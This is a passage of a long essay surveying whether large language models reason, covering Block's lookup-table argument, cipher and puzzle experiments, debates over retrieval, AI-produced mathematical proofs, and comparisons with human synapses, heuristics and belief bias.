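4. It can notice and repair its own errors. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, comes close to this view. He writes that finding shortcuts is not reasoning unless the system can establish from first principles that its hunch is right.

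Even a system that meets several of these criteria may not seem to reason. A pocket calculator carries digits from one column to the next, adds numbers that nobody has added before, and handles familiar and unfamiliar numbers in the same way. But it can't detect its own mistakes, and few people would say that it reasons.

### Why right answers may not be enough

Block (1981) argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that no number of sensible answers can show that a system is intelligent, by which he meant roughly that it has thought or reason. He imagined programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list would be enormous but finite, because a person can type only so much in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

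The machine that uses this list is very simple. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further sentence, it finds the conversations that match everything so far. It could talk as sensibly as a person for an hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers had thought up every reply. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant himself.

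Block was arguing against behaviourism about intelligence, the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, replied on the behaviourist's behalf. He agreed that the machine lacks intelligence but attributed this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. It produces only the words its programmers gave it, like a man who recites love poetry while someone whispers him the lines. Ben-Yami seems to count the source of the words as part of the behaviour, which a stricter behaviourist might not allow.

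A behaviourist can also point out that a real model is far too small to store an answer to every possible question. If it reliably answers questions that a tester picks at random from a huge range, it can't be relying on a stored list. Block's argument is stronger against tests that reuse well-known questions. He also accepted that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems could have intelligence of its own.

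People can easily mistake stored answers for new ones. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who owns the website that listed the problems as open, had used "open" to mean only that he didn't know of a solution.

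### Familiar and unfamiliar codes

To tell whether a model is following a procedure or relying on familiar cases, researchers need a task whose common cases are not also the easy ones. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "CAT" becomes "FDW". A shift of 13 takes the most counting to undo, because larger shifts can be undone faster by counting forwards and continuing from Z to A. But 13 is also by far the most common shift on the internet, where people use it to hide spoilers.

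A model that had only memorised examples should do best at a shift of 13, while a model that counted, with some chance of a mistake at each place, should do worst there. The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B on seven-letter strings and found signs of both. Accuracy generally fell as the shift approached the middle of the alphabet and recovered towards 25, which is equivalent to one step forwards, but it also jumped at 13.

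GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how likely the decoded string was, ranging from 26% for strings such as "xcbrouw" to 70% for words such as "mariner". Sometimes the model wrote the right letters one by one and then gave a different, more common word as its answer. The same tendency could also lead it to the right answer. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 got at least one letter wrong but the whole word right in 55 of 100 cases when the words were likely, and in only 19 when the strings were unlikely. This looks like error repair, but the model may simply have been guessing a familiar word.

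GPT-4 did use its written steps, however. Without a chain of thought, it got nothing right for most shifts, while decoding one letter at a time raised its average accuracy to 32%. When the researchers told it to follow the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each letter, accuracy fell to about the level without a chain of thought. It was also nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters. GPT-4 could evidently carry out the procedure, but with letters it did so unreliably, and familiarity influenced the result. It therefore met the criterion about using intermediate results but failed the one about logical form.

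Prabhakar and colleagues called this a noisy version of true reasoning. In a LessWrong discussion, someone who thinks of models as collections of heuristics objected that chained heuristics would also make accuracy fall with distance, just as it does for a system that counts and makes mistakes. One heuristic might turn b into a, another c into b, and so on, with a limit on how many the model can combine. The objection is correct, and accuracy scores can't settle the question. But the objector also agreed that heuristics combined in this way could show what McCoy, a co-author of the study, would call reasoning, so the two sides now expected the same behaviour and disagreed about what to call it.

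These models are old, and newer ones may decode letters perfectly. The design is still useful because it can detect the influence of familiarity even in a model that is usually right.

### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether a procedure continues to work on longer problems. The researchers, from Apple, gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time, and a simulator checked every move. The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On each puzzle, accuracy declined with size and then collapsed to nearly zero:

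| Puzzle | Task | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own is there | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
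| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 4 to 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1, depending on whether it picked tokens at random |

Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. Even when the prompt included the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, so that the models only had to follow it, they failed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

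In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, yet the researchers counted the models' answers to such problems as failures. Tower of Hanoi also needs very long answers. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows for only 12 or 13 disks, and one model wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

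The point about unsolvable puzzles is right, and the revised version of the Apple paper leaves them out. But the models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable. Output length doesn't explain the Hanoi results either. A full solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40. Stopping early to save space wouldn't cause a wrong move. The program is also weak evidence of reasoning, because solving Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise that a model could recall.

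Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when they kept the answers short by asking for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, the model began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved the same disks back and forth.

On River Crossing, though, Gemini reliably solved problems with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. The solution takes about 200 crossings, but they are repetitive because one pair can ferry each of the others over in turn. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where few sequences of moves work. Size alone is evidently a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model.

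The Hanoi collapse may also be the result of small errors accumulating. If a model gets 99% of moves right and never repairs a mistake, it solves six disks 53% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and nine disks less than 1%. Its accuracy per move stays the same, but each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle. The disks had random labels, so a memorised solution would have been of little use. Accuracy fell with the number of moves roughly as it would if small random errors accumulated, which the paper presents as evidence that the models had not failed to reason.

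Accumulated errors probably explain much of the Hanoi result, but not all of Apple's findings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, but made a mistake within the first 50 moves with 12. At a constant error rate, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both. A model that fails at the fourth crossing of an 11-move River Crossing problem has also made too few moves for errors to accumulate much. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that larger versions of that puzzle are rare on the web.

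### Are newer models immune?

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He added that it would be interesting to revisit the results, but nobody seems to have published a test of GPT-5.5 or any later model on Apple's four puzzles.

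*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) used nine types of puzzle, including Tower of Hanoi, and reports a sharp collapse beyond a certain length in models up to GPT-5 Pro. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 attempted 21 types of logic puzzle at four levels of difficulty. On ten of those types, it solved all 50 trivial puzzles and 33 of 50 normal ones, but only 4 of 50 hard ones. On six of the ten, it also wrote less for hard puzzles than for normal ones, as the models Apple tested had. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro both came before GPT-5.5, so these results are consistent with Bubeck's claim.

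In *The Token Games* (2026), where models set puzzles for one another, GPT-5.5 solved 97.6% of the puzzles it received, and GPT-4o solved 20.8%. But these are different puzzles, and nobody increased their size step by step to see whether performance would collapse.

There is also some evidence that familiarity still influenced GPT-5.5. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model approached games that came without instructions. In one game, it correctly noticed that objects moved as mirror images, but instead of building on this it kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. Later models, such as GPT-6 Astra, do much better on these games. Bubeck could be right about Apple's puzzles, and an outside group could test this cheaply.

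### The case for retrieval

Kambhampati calls what language models do "approximate retrieval" rather than reasoning. A model reconstructs likely text word by word from what it absorbed in training, instead of returning a stored item exactly as a database does. The result may be entirely new, so he is not claiming that models only repeat what they have read. He told Quanta Magazine that he places language models between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

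On this view, the text that a model writes before answering works like mumbling to jog one's memory. It makes a good continuation more likely, whether or not it describes a valid argument. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) calls it dangerous to describe such text as thinking, because this confuses people about how the models work and how to use them.

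This account explains why irrelevant traces can work as well as correct ones and why GPT-4 was unusually good at the most common cipher. It also explains why models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where a checker can reward any text that leads to a right answer. Kambhampati thinks Apple's researchers found how many steps of a procedure a model's training lets it imitate. Newer models can imitate more steps, but in his view they mostly still have not learned the procedure.

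Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on visual puzzles designed to be easy for people in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). In each puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked the models to state the rule as well as produce the grid, then judged the stated rules by hand. According to Quanta Magazine, models could do very well on such puzzles using "surface-level 'shortcuts'".

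Suppose the intended rule is to remove the smallest shape, and the smallest shape is always red. A model that removes the red shape gives the right answer but would fail if the smallest shape were blue. By the criterion of logical form, it has not understood the puzzle, even if it scores 100%. One weakness of this method is that the rule a model states may not be the one it used, so a bad stated rule doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut.

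Cunningham's *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* makes the boldest prediction of the three, that a task's rarity predicts models' failures better than it predicts people's. Researchers could test this, though apparently nobody has, by measuring the rarity and difficulty of many tasks and comparing how models and people perform on them. If rarity affected models no more than people on equally difficult tasks, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

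The theory contains an exception that could make it much harder to refute. Cunningham allows that a model can do a rare task if it can break the task into common ones. His example is a request to multiply 132 by 832 and name the capital of Bolivia, which is probably rare but combines two common tasks. He credits recent models with only basic decompositions of this kind. If a model could also find a long series of common steps, each depending on the last, the exception would cover most of what people call reasoning, and the theory would be nearly the same as the argument it seems to oppose.

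### What a new proof shows

The strongest evidence against a simple retrieval theory comes from mathematics. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, according to Quanta Magazine. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bubeck said the model had relied on its chain of thought and not on a proof checker. OpenAI has published only a summary of that chain, which two human experts rewrote with the help of another model. Kambhampati didn't dispute the achievement and said "we are in wondrous times".

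On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question in theoretical computer science. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

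A computer has checked some of this work. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in November that about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. A proof that passes almost certainly proves the statement as written in Lean, but people still have to confirm that this statement means what the paper claims. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* notes that independent mathematicians also need to assess the results' assumptions and significance.

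The other results are less certain. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones.

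Some results will be hard for anyone to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

Even if many of the unchecked proofs turn out to be wrong, a retrieval theory has to explain the ones that are right and new. Since the model can't have found those proofs whole in its training data, the theory has to explain how it chose the right familiar steps and put them together. If a proof has 20 steps and ten familiar moves look plausible at each, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try one by one. The average result reportedly took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so something must have narrowed the choice as the proof went along, most likely what the earlier steps had established.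 A model that chooses its steps this way is using its intermediate results, whether the process is called retrieval or reasoning.

People who attribute the proofs to retrieval can reasonably reply that the proofs may be close to known work. A problem can stay open because it is hard or because few people have tried it. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions and suggested that the model had posed them itself. If it did, it may have picked problems that suited methods it already knew, and a proof might then need only one new combination of standard results. To find out, specialists would have to compare the proofs with earlier papers and judge how much is new.

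A dispute about another result shows why the origin of the ideas matters. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation were true, the proof could still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence of the model's own reasoning.

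Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. He asked for this as a matter of open science, but the list would also be a good test of the lookup-table theory. If the theory is right, the failures should be concentrated among problems far from anything in the literature, including some that an expert would find fairly easy.

### What the disagreement is about

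Some of the dispute is factual, and researchers could test it. They could run GPT-5.5 and its successors on Apple's puzzles, or measure whether rarity predicts the models' failures. Outsiders with access to raw chains of thought could also test whether a proof attempt depends on its written steps. Kambhampati and Bubeck would presumably expect different results.

Other parts of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the results. People who accept the first criterion can already say that models reason on some tasks, while those who require strict adherence to logical form can point to shortcuts and decline to call it reasoning. They may also disagree about what counts as the reasoner. Kambhampati and Mitchell both note that ordinary software often guides a model and verifies its output. If Lean rejects ten faulty proofs and the model then writes a sound one, the combined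 system has detected its errors, but the model itself may not have.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned in 1976 that a researcher who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" is likely to mislead people, including himself. He recommended calling it something like "G0034" and seeing whether one could still convince anyone that it understood. The same could be done with "reasoning", and most of the experiments described here would be just as informative without the word.

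For people who rely on these systems, the most important disagreement is about reliability. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta that people want an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". Unreliability matters less in mathematics when a program can check the proof. Mitchell worries about fields without such a checker, where a model that has been right for the wrong reasons may fail on the first unusual case, and the user may have no way to tell.

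## The comparison with human thought

People are sometimes right for the wrong reasons too, and hardly anyone concludes that people can't reason. The LessWrong commenter who compared models with brains relied on this. Written out, the comparison is an argument:

1. Human thoughts come from unreliable mechanisms.
2. Linked together, such thoughts achieve reasoning.
3. So a system can reason even if its mechanisms are unreliable.

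One counterexample refutes a claim of impossibility, so anyone who accepts the two premises has to give up the view that simple circuits alone prevent a language model from reasoning. But the argument doesn't show that any model does reason, because a system can be built from simple parts and still be unable to reason.

The comparison also affects how much we learn by finding a crude circuit. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model reasons. If systems that reason contain crude mechanisms as often as systems that don't, the discovery shouldn't change that estimate. If reasoning systems contain them only half as often, the estimate should fall to 33%. The human example makes the first case more plausible, but humans are only one species, so the evidence is limited.

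The "unreliable mechanisms" in the first premise could mean neurons or the habits of thought that psychologists study, and the evidence differs for each.

### Synapses that often fail

Neurons communicate mainly at synapses, where an electrical pulse, or spike, in one cell can trigger the release of a chemical that affects the next. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* (Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham, 2020) explains that about half the spikes that reach a typical synapse trigger no release. The probability of release ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and experiments in living animals suggest values towards the low end. If ten spikes reach a cell at about the same time, typically only two to eight have any effect, and the size of the effect varies too. This failure rate is far above the 1% or so that von Neumann's constructions could tolerate.

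A connection between neurons can have several release sites and still often fail to transmit a signal. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* cites data in which the chance that every site fails is 0.3 to 0.4, even with as many as ten sites. If ten sites were identical and independent, that failure rate would mean each released only about 10% of the time.

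Human synapses may be more reliable than those of the rodents that neuroscientists usually study. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, a review, describes connections between excitatory neurons in the upper layers of the human cortex as substantially reliable. Molnár, Rózsa and colleagues (2016), in *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release*, compared one type of connection in humans and rats. This connection has about three points of contact in both species, but each contact has 6.2 release sites in humans and 1.6 in rats. If every site released independently 20% of the time, the whole connection would fail on 34% of spikes in rats and on less than 2% in humans.

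A single failure also matters little to the receiving cell. *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons* (de Kock and Feldmeyer, 2023) puts the median effect of one excitatory neuron on another at half a millivolt, far too small to make a resting cell fire. A human neuron in the upper cortex combines input from an estimated 20,000 to 30,000 excitatory synapses.

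Neurons can fire with precise timing once the input has arrived. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, blocked the synapses in slices of rat cortex and injected current directly into single cells. With a steady current, the timing of the first spike varied by about 0.6 milliseconds between trials, but by the end of the 0.9-second pulse the variation had grown to 31 milliseconds. They then used a current that fluctuated as real input does, with the same fluctuations in every trial. In the best recordings from each cell, nearly every spike recurred to within a millisecond. So the unreliability comes mostly from the connections between cells, and much less from how the cells produce spikes.

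Large populations of neurons can compensate for the unreliability of single neurons. In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once while mice looked at images with different orientations. Single neurons responded differently each time to the same image, but a weighted combination of many neurons could distinguish 45 degrees from 46 on 95% of test trials. The mice could only tell apart angles that differed by about 29 degrees. In *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination*, Sriram, Li and colleagues (2019) also found that single neurons were unreliable for images that mice could barely see, and that combining neurons quickly improved accuracy.

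Averaging helps less when neurons make the same errors. *Exploiting the geometry of the solution space* cites simulations in which even a large population was only two to three times as accurate as one neuron. The formula for correlated votes among copies of a model gives a similar limit. With a correlation of 0.15, averaging any number of neurons is at most about as accurate as averaging seven independent ones, which would make the typical error 2.6 times smaller than a single neuron's. Stringer's group could do much better by giving each neuron its own weight. If two neurons share the same noise but respond in opposite ways when a line tilts, subtracting one from the other removes the noise and keeps the signal. But the researchers chose those weights themselves, and the mice's poor performance suggests that their brains don't use the information this way, at least for this task.

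Noise may even be useful. A signal slightly too weak to make a neuron fire will sometimes get through if noise is added to it. Releasing less neurotransmitter also saves energy. Rusakov and colleagues report calculations in which synapses transmit the most information per release when they fail about as often as real synapses do.

All this supports the first premise, but the resemblance to language models is weaker than it looks. Synapses fail at random, so others can compensate, whereas a language model's circuits make the same mistake whenever they get the same input. Human habits of thought are a closer match, because they also go wrong in predictable ways.

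### Heuristics and slow thinking

In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, but it makes plane crashes seem more common than they are. Some famous results in this field depend on the details of the experiment. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, note that several studies found the opposite of one well-known bias in a different setting. They consider it much better established that people reason more accurately when a problem's content agrees with their beliefs.

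In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Training doesn't fully protect people from logical mistakes. Academic mathematicians solved the Wason selection task, a standard logic puzzle, less than half the time when its content was arbitrary.

Working memory is small as well. George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind, and Nelson Cowan later put the number closer to four. Most people therefore can't multiply 4,738 by 6,925 in their heads but can do it on paper, where they need to attend to only a few digits at a time. Writing down the steps helps them in much the same way that a chain of thought helps a language model.

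Psychologists often divide thinking into two systems. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and limited by working memory. The LessWrong commenter who wrote that people would be nothing without System 2 meant that deliberate thinking links the products of System 1 into something better. Another participant pointed to experienced firefighters. According to research that Kahneman describes, they seldom compare options, but recognise a type of situation and do what has worked before.

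Critics object that the theory's list of features doesn't divide mental processes into two groups. A skilled typist's finger movements are fast and effortless but also intentional, so they have features of both systems. Melnikoff and Bargh argued in 2018 that there is little evidence that such features occur together. Kahneman called the two systems fictitious characters that make the findings easier to describe. Defenders such as Evans and Stanovich now define deliberate thinking more narrowly, as whatever requires working memory, and treat its slowness as typical but not essential.

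The argument requires only that people can solve some problems in several steps that they can't solve in one, whether or not the mind has two systems. Lampinen and colleagues found some evidence for this in their own version of the Wason task, where people who took longer were more accurate. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, did better than chance when it described a realistic situation. They did no better than chance when the content was arbitrary, so slow thinking did not free them from the influence of content. The study didn't assign people to think slowly, so those who did may simply have been more motivated.

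### Minds made of simpler parts

The idea that intelligence comes from unintelligent parts is much older than language models. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky described the mind as a collection of agents, each doing something so simple that it needs no thought. In his best-known example, a child builds a tower of blocks. An agent named Builder switches on other agents that begin the tower, add blocks and decide when to stop. Adding a block requires agents that find one, get it and put it in place, and getting it requires agents that grasp and move. Builder seems to know how to build towers when it is considered together with the agents it switches on, but switching them on is all it does itself.

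The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a similar picture to answer an objection. If we explain seeing by a little person in the head who looks at an inner screen, we then have to explain how that person sees. Dennett argued in *Brainstorms* (1978) that the explanation makes progress as long as we replace each little person with a team of stupider ones. The agents at the bottom only have to answer yes or no, which a simple machine can do.

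Both accounts describe what an explanation of intelligence could look like, but neither is evidence that a particular system works this way. Dennett's version also requires intermediate levels between the simplest parts and the overall behaviour. Researchers found such a level for the logic problem in Gemma-2-9B, where groups of attention heads locate a rule, move information, check facts and select the answer. For most of what language models do, we know some of the simplest parts and the final behaviour but very little about what connects them.

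Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that the connections have to be of a particular kind. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by saying that thoughts are built from symbols, like sentences, and that mental processes respond to how the symbols are arranged. A network that only learned associations could acquire one of these thoughts without the other. If a network always had both, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say it was running a symbol system, much as a computer's transistors run a program.

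They could accept everything above about synapses, since symbols can run on noisy hardware, but they would object to the second premise, that merely linking unreliable thoughts produces reasoning. They think the links have to preserve structure, so the comparison supports the case for reasoning in language models only if the models' circuits also preserve structure. The evidence that they do is mixed. An induction pair treats every token alike, as a rule with a variable would, but replacing "France" with "China" inside a Claude model changed the answers correctly in only some trials.

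Human errors are also a problem for this view. If people reasoned by applying rules to symbols, the subject of an argument shouldn't affect their reasoning, but it clearly does. Fodor and Pylyshyn's defenders can reply that people have a system for applying such rules but often fail to use it properly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest instead that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in both people and models.

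In *Kluge* (2008), Gary Marcus called the human mind a makeshift construction that evolution assembled by modifying whatever was already there. Human memory, for example, depends on cues and context, whereas a computer looks up the address where it stored the information. Memories of parking on other days can therefore make us forget where we parked today. Marcus also says that reasoning models do not reliably go beyond familiar problems. The two positions are compatible because he has long argued that the mind, however clumsy, includes machinery for manipulating symbols. Someone can therefore accept that people are makeshift reasoners and still deny that language models reason.

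### Where people and models differ

Several people in the LessWrong discussion thought the comparison overlooked important differences. The person who proposed the theory stressed that people keep a large internal state while thinking, whereas a model has to continue from tokens. If each layer takes five milliseconds, roughly the time a neuron needs to fire, a hundred layers would correspond to half a second of thought. A person then carries on from where that half second ended, but the model has to start again at the bottom layer.

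The participant who had mentioned firefighters replied that human short-term memory is limited too, and guessed that the difference was less than a factor of ten. A model can also read its earlier internal states, and it seems to keep some intermediate results in a shared format. But unlike a person, it can't keep revising an idea without writing it down, because it runs out of layers. This limits how much a model can do silently, but doesn't prevent it from reasoning in writing.

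Another participant compared evolution with gradient descent. Mutations are random, and natural selection acts on their effects over a whole lifetime. An animal benefits every time it uses a general ability to learn, so evolution should favour that ability strongly. Gradient descent changes each weight to improve the prediction on particular examples. It could therefore produce many narrow fixes and never reach a general method that would be worse at first but much better in the end.

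One reply was that natural selection mostly produces narrow intelligence too, and that humans are an exception. For about its first two billion years, life consisted only of single cells. Marcus's account of the mind as a series of modifications also makes evolution look less like a search for general solutions. Gradient descent, meanwhile, sometimes finds general mechanisms. The training program averages its adjustments over many examples, so a mechanism that helps with all of them is reinforced more consistently than one that helps with a few. Induction heads, which work on any repeated sequence, are presumably a result of this.

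The participant who proposed the theory also conceded that what people learn during their lives looks rather like a fragmented bag of heuristics. Gradient descent may resemble that learning more than it resembles evolution. If so, the contrast is more about where people's general ability to learn came from than about whether their everyday knowledge is better organised than a model's.

People also keep learning from what they do, whereas a deployed model's weights normally stay the same until its developers train it again. A model can still use new information within a conversation. In one of Lampinen and colleagues' tests, adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised a strongly biased model's accuracy to nearly perfect. The model would lose this improvement once the examples were no longer in the prompt.

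Reasoning doesn't seem to require the ability to form lasting memories, though that ability is very useful for a long project. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests. His case suggests that a system that can't learn permanently from its work may still be able to reason about a problem it is given.

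### Mistakes that people and models share

If models reason somewhat as people do, they might make the same mistakes. One such mistake is what psychologists call belief bias, in which people find an invalid argument more tempting because its conclusion is true. For example, "All flowers need water and roses need water, therefore roses are flowers" is more tempting than "All insects need oxygen and mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects", although both have the same invalid form.

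Lampinen and colleagues gave newly written problems to people and to several language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. In the easiest problems, they had to draw a conclusion from premises such as "puddles are bigger than seas". People and models did well on these, and the content did not significantly affect their accuracy. On arguments like the ones about roses and mice, people and all five models were significantly more accurate when belief agreed with logic.

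The Wason task was the hardest. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, one must turn over the D and the 7, but many people choose the D and the 3. If the rule is instead that people drinking alcohol must be at least 21, far more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The five models also did better with realistic rules, although the advantage was only marginally significant for two of them.

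On the two easier tasks, the problems that people got wrong more often also tended to be harder for models, even among problems of the same type. Models were also less confident on problems that took people longer. But people and models made different mistakes in the Wason task. People mostly picked the cards that the rule mentions, while models did this less and more often chose an irrelevant card like the F.

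Newer models have largely overcome the bias on simple arguments. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 arguments, though they did not test people. These are some of their results:

| Model | Accuracy when belief agrees with logic | Accuracy when they conflict | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
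| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98.6% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | 46.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 |

The average gap was 10.8 points, but the larger gaps are misleading. Half the arguments used nonsense words such as "blargs", and the study counted their conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, a model that rejected every argument would have a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. That tendency alone, without any belief bias, would have produced a gap of about 43 points. Gemma 3 27B tended to accept too many arguments, which helps explain its negative gap. The small gaps of the best models are more informative, because those models rarely rejected valid arguments or accepted invalid ones.

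More recent models still show biases on other tasks. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a belief when given evidence against it. It found significant confirmation bias, a tendency to favour what one already believes, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. On the study's measure of bias, GPT-5.1 scored 0.94 for rules that normally hold but have exceptions, and 0.25 for whether a category's properties carry over to its members. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. This resembles the human pattern in which slower answers are better, but the scores can't show that the cause is the same.

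### Do shared mistakes mean shared mechanisms?

Lampinen and colleagues propose two possible explanations for why language models share people's belief bias. Models could have picked it up from text written by people who had the bias. Or people and models could each have learned that believable statements are usually true, which helps in everyday life and in predicting ordinary text. In both cases, their mistakes would match even if the mechanisms behind them were very different.

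Looking inside language models gives more direct evidence, but only about the models. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), earlier researchers found a circuit in these models for such arguments, and other attention heads that encode beliefs can interfere with it. Researchers would need to find a comparable arrangement in the brain before calling this a shared mechanism. Even in models, the mechanisms behind the bias are poorly understood, according to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025).

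Models and brains share some similarities at a finer level. Lampinen's group cites work in which language models predicted nearly all the explainable variation in the brain's responses to sentences. But good predictions require only that the two systems track related information, which they could still process differently. People also seem to use frontal brain regions outside the language areas to override a tempting answer, whereas a transformer has no separate component for this. A language model does not have to be a transformer, however. In *The Dragon Hatchling*, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) claim that a network of neuron-like units with only local interactions can rival GPT-2-style transformers of up to a billion parameters.

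Lampinen and colleagues suggest varying models' training data and methods to find out where the shared mistakes come from. For example, researchers could remove faulty arguments with believable conclusions from a model's training text. If the model still accepted such arguments, it could not have learned the mistake by copying it.
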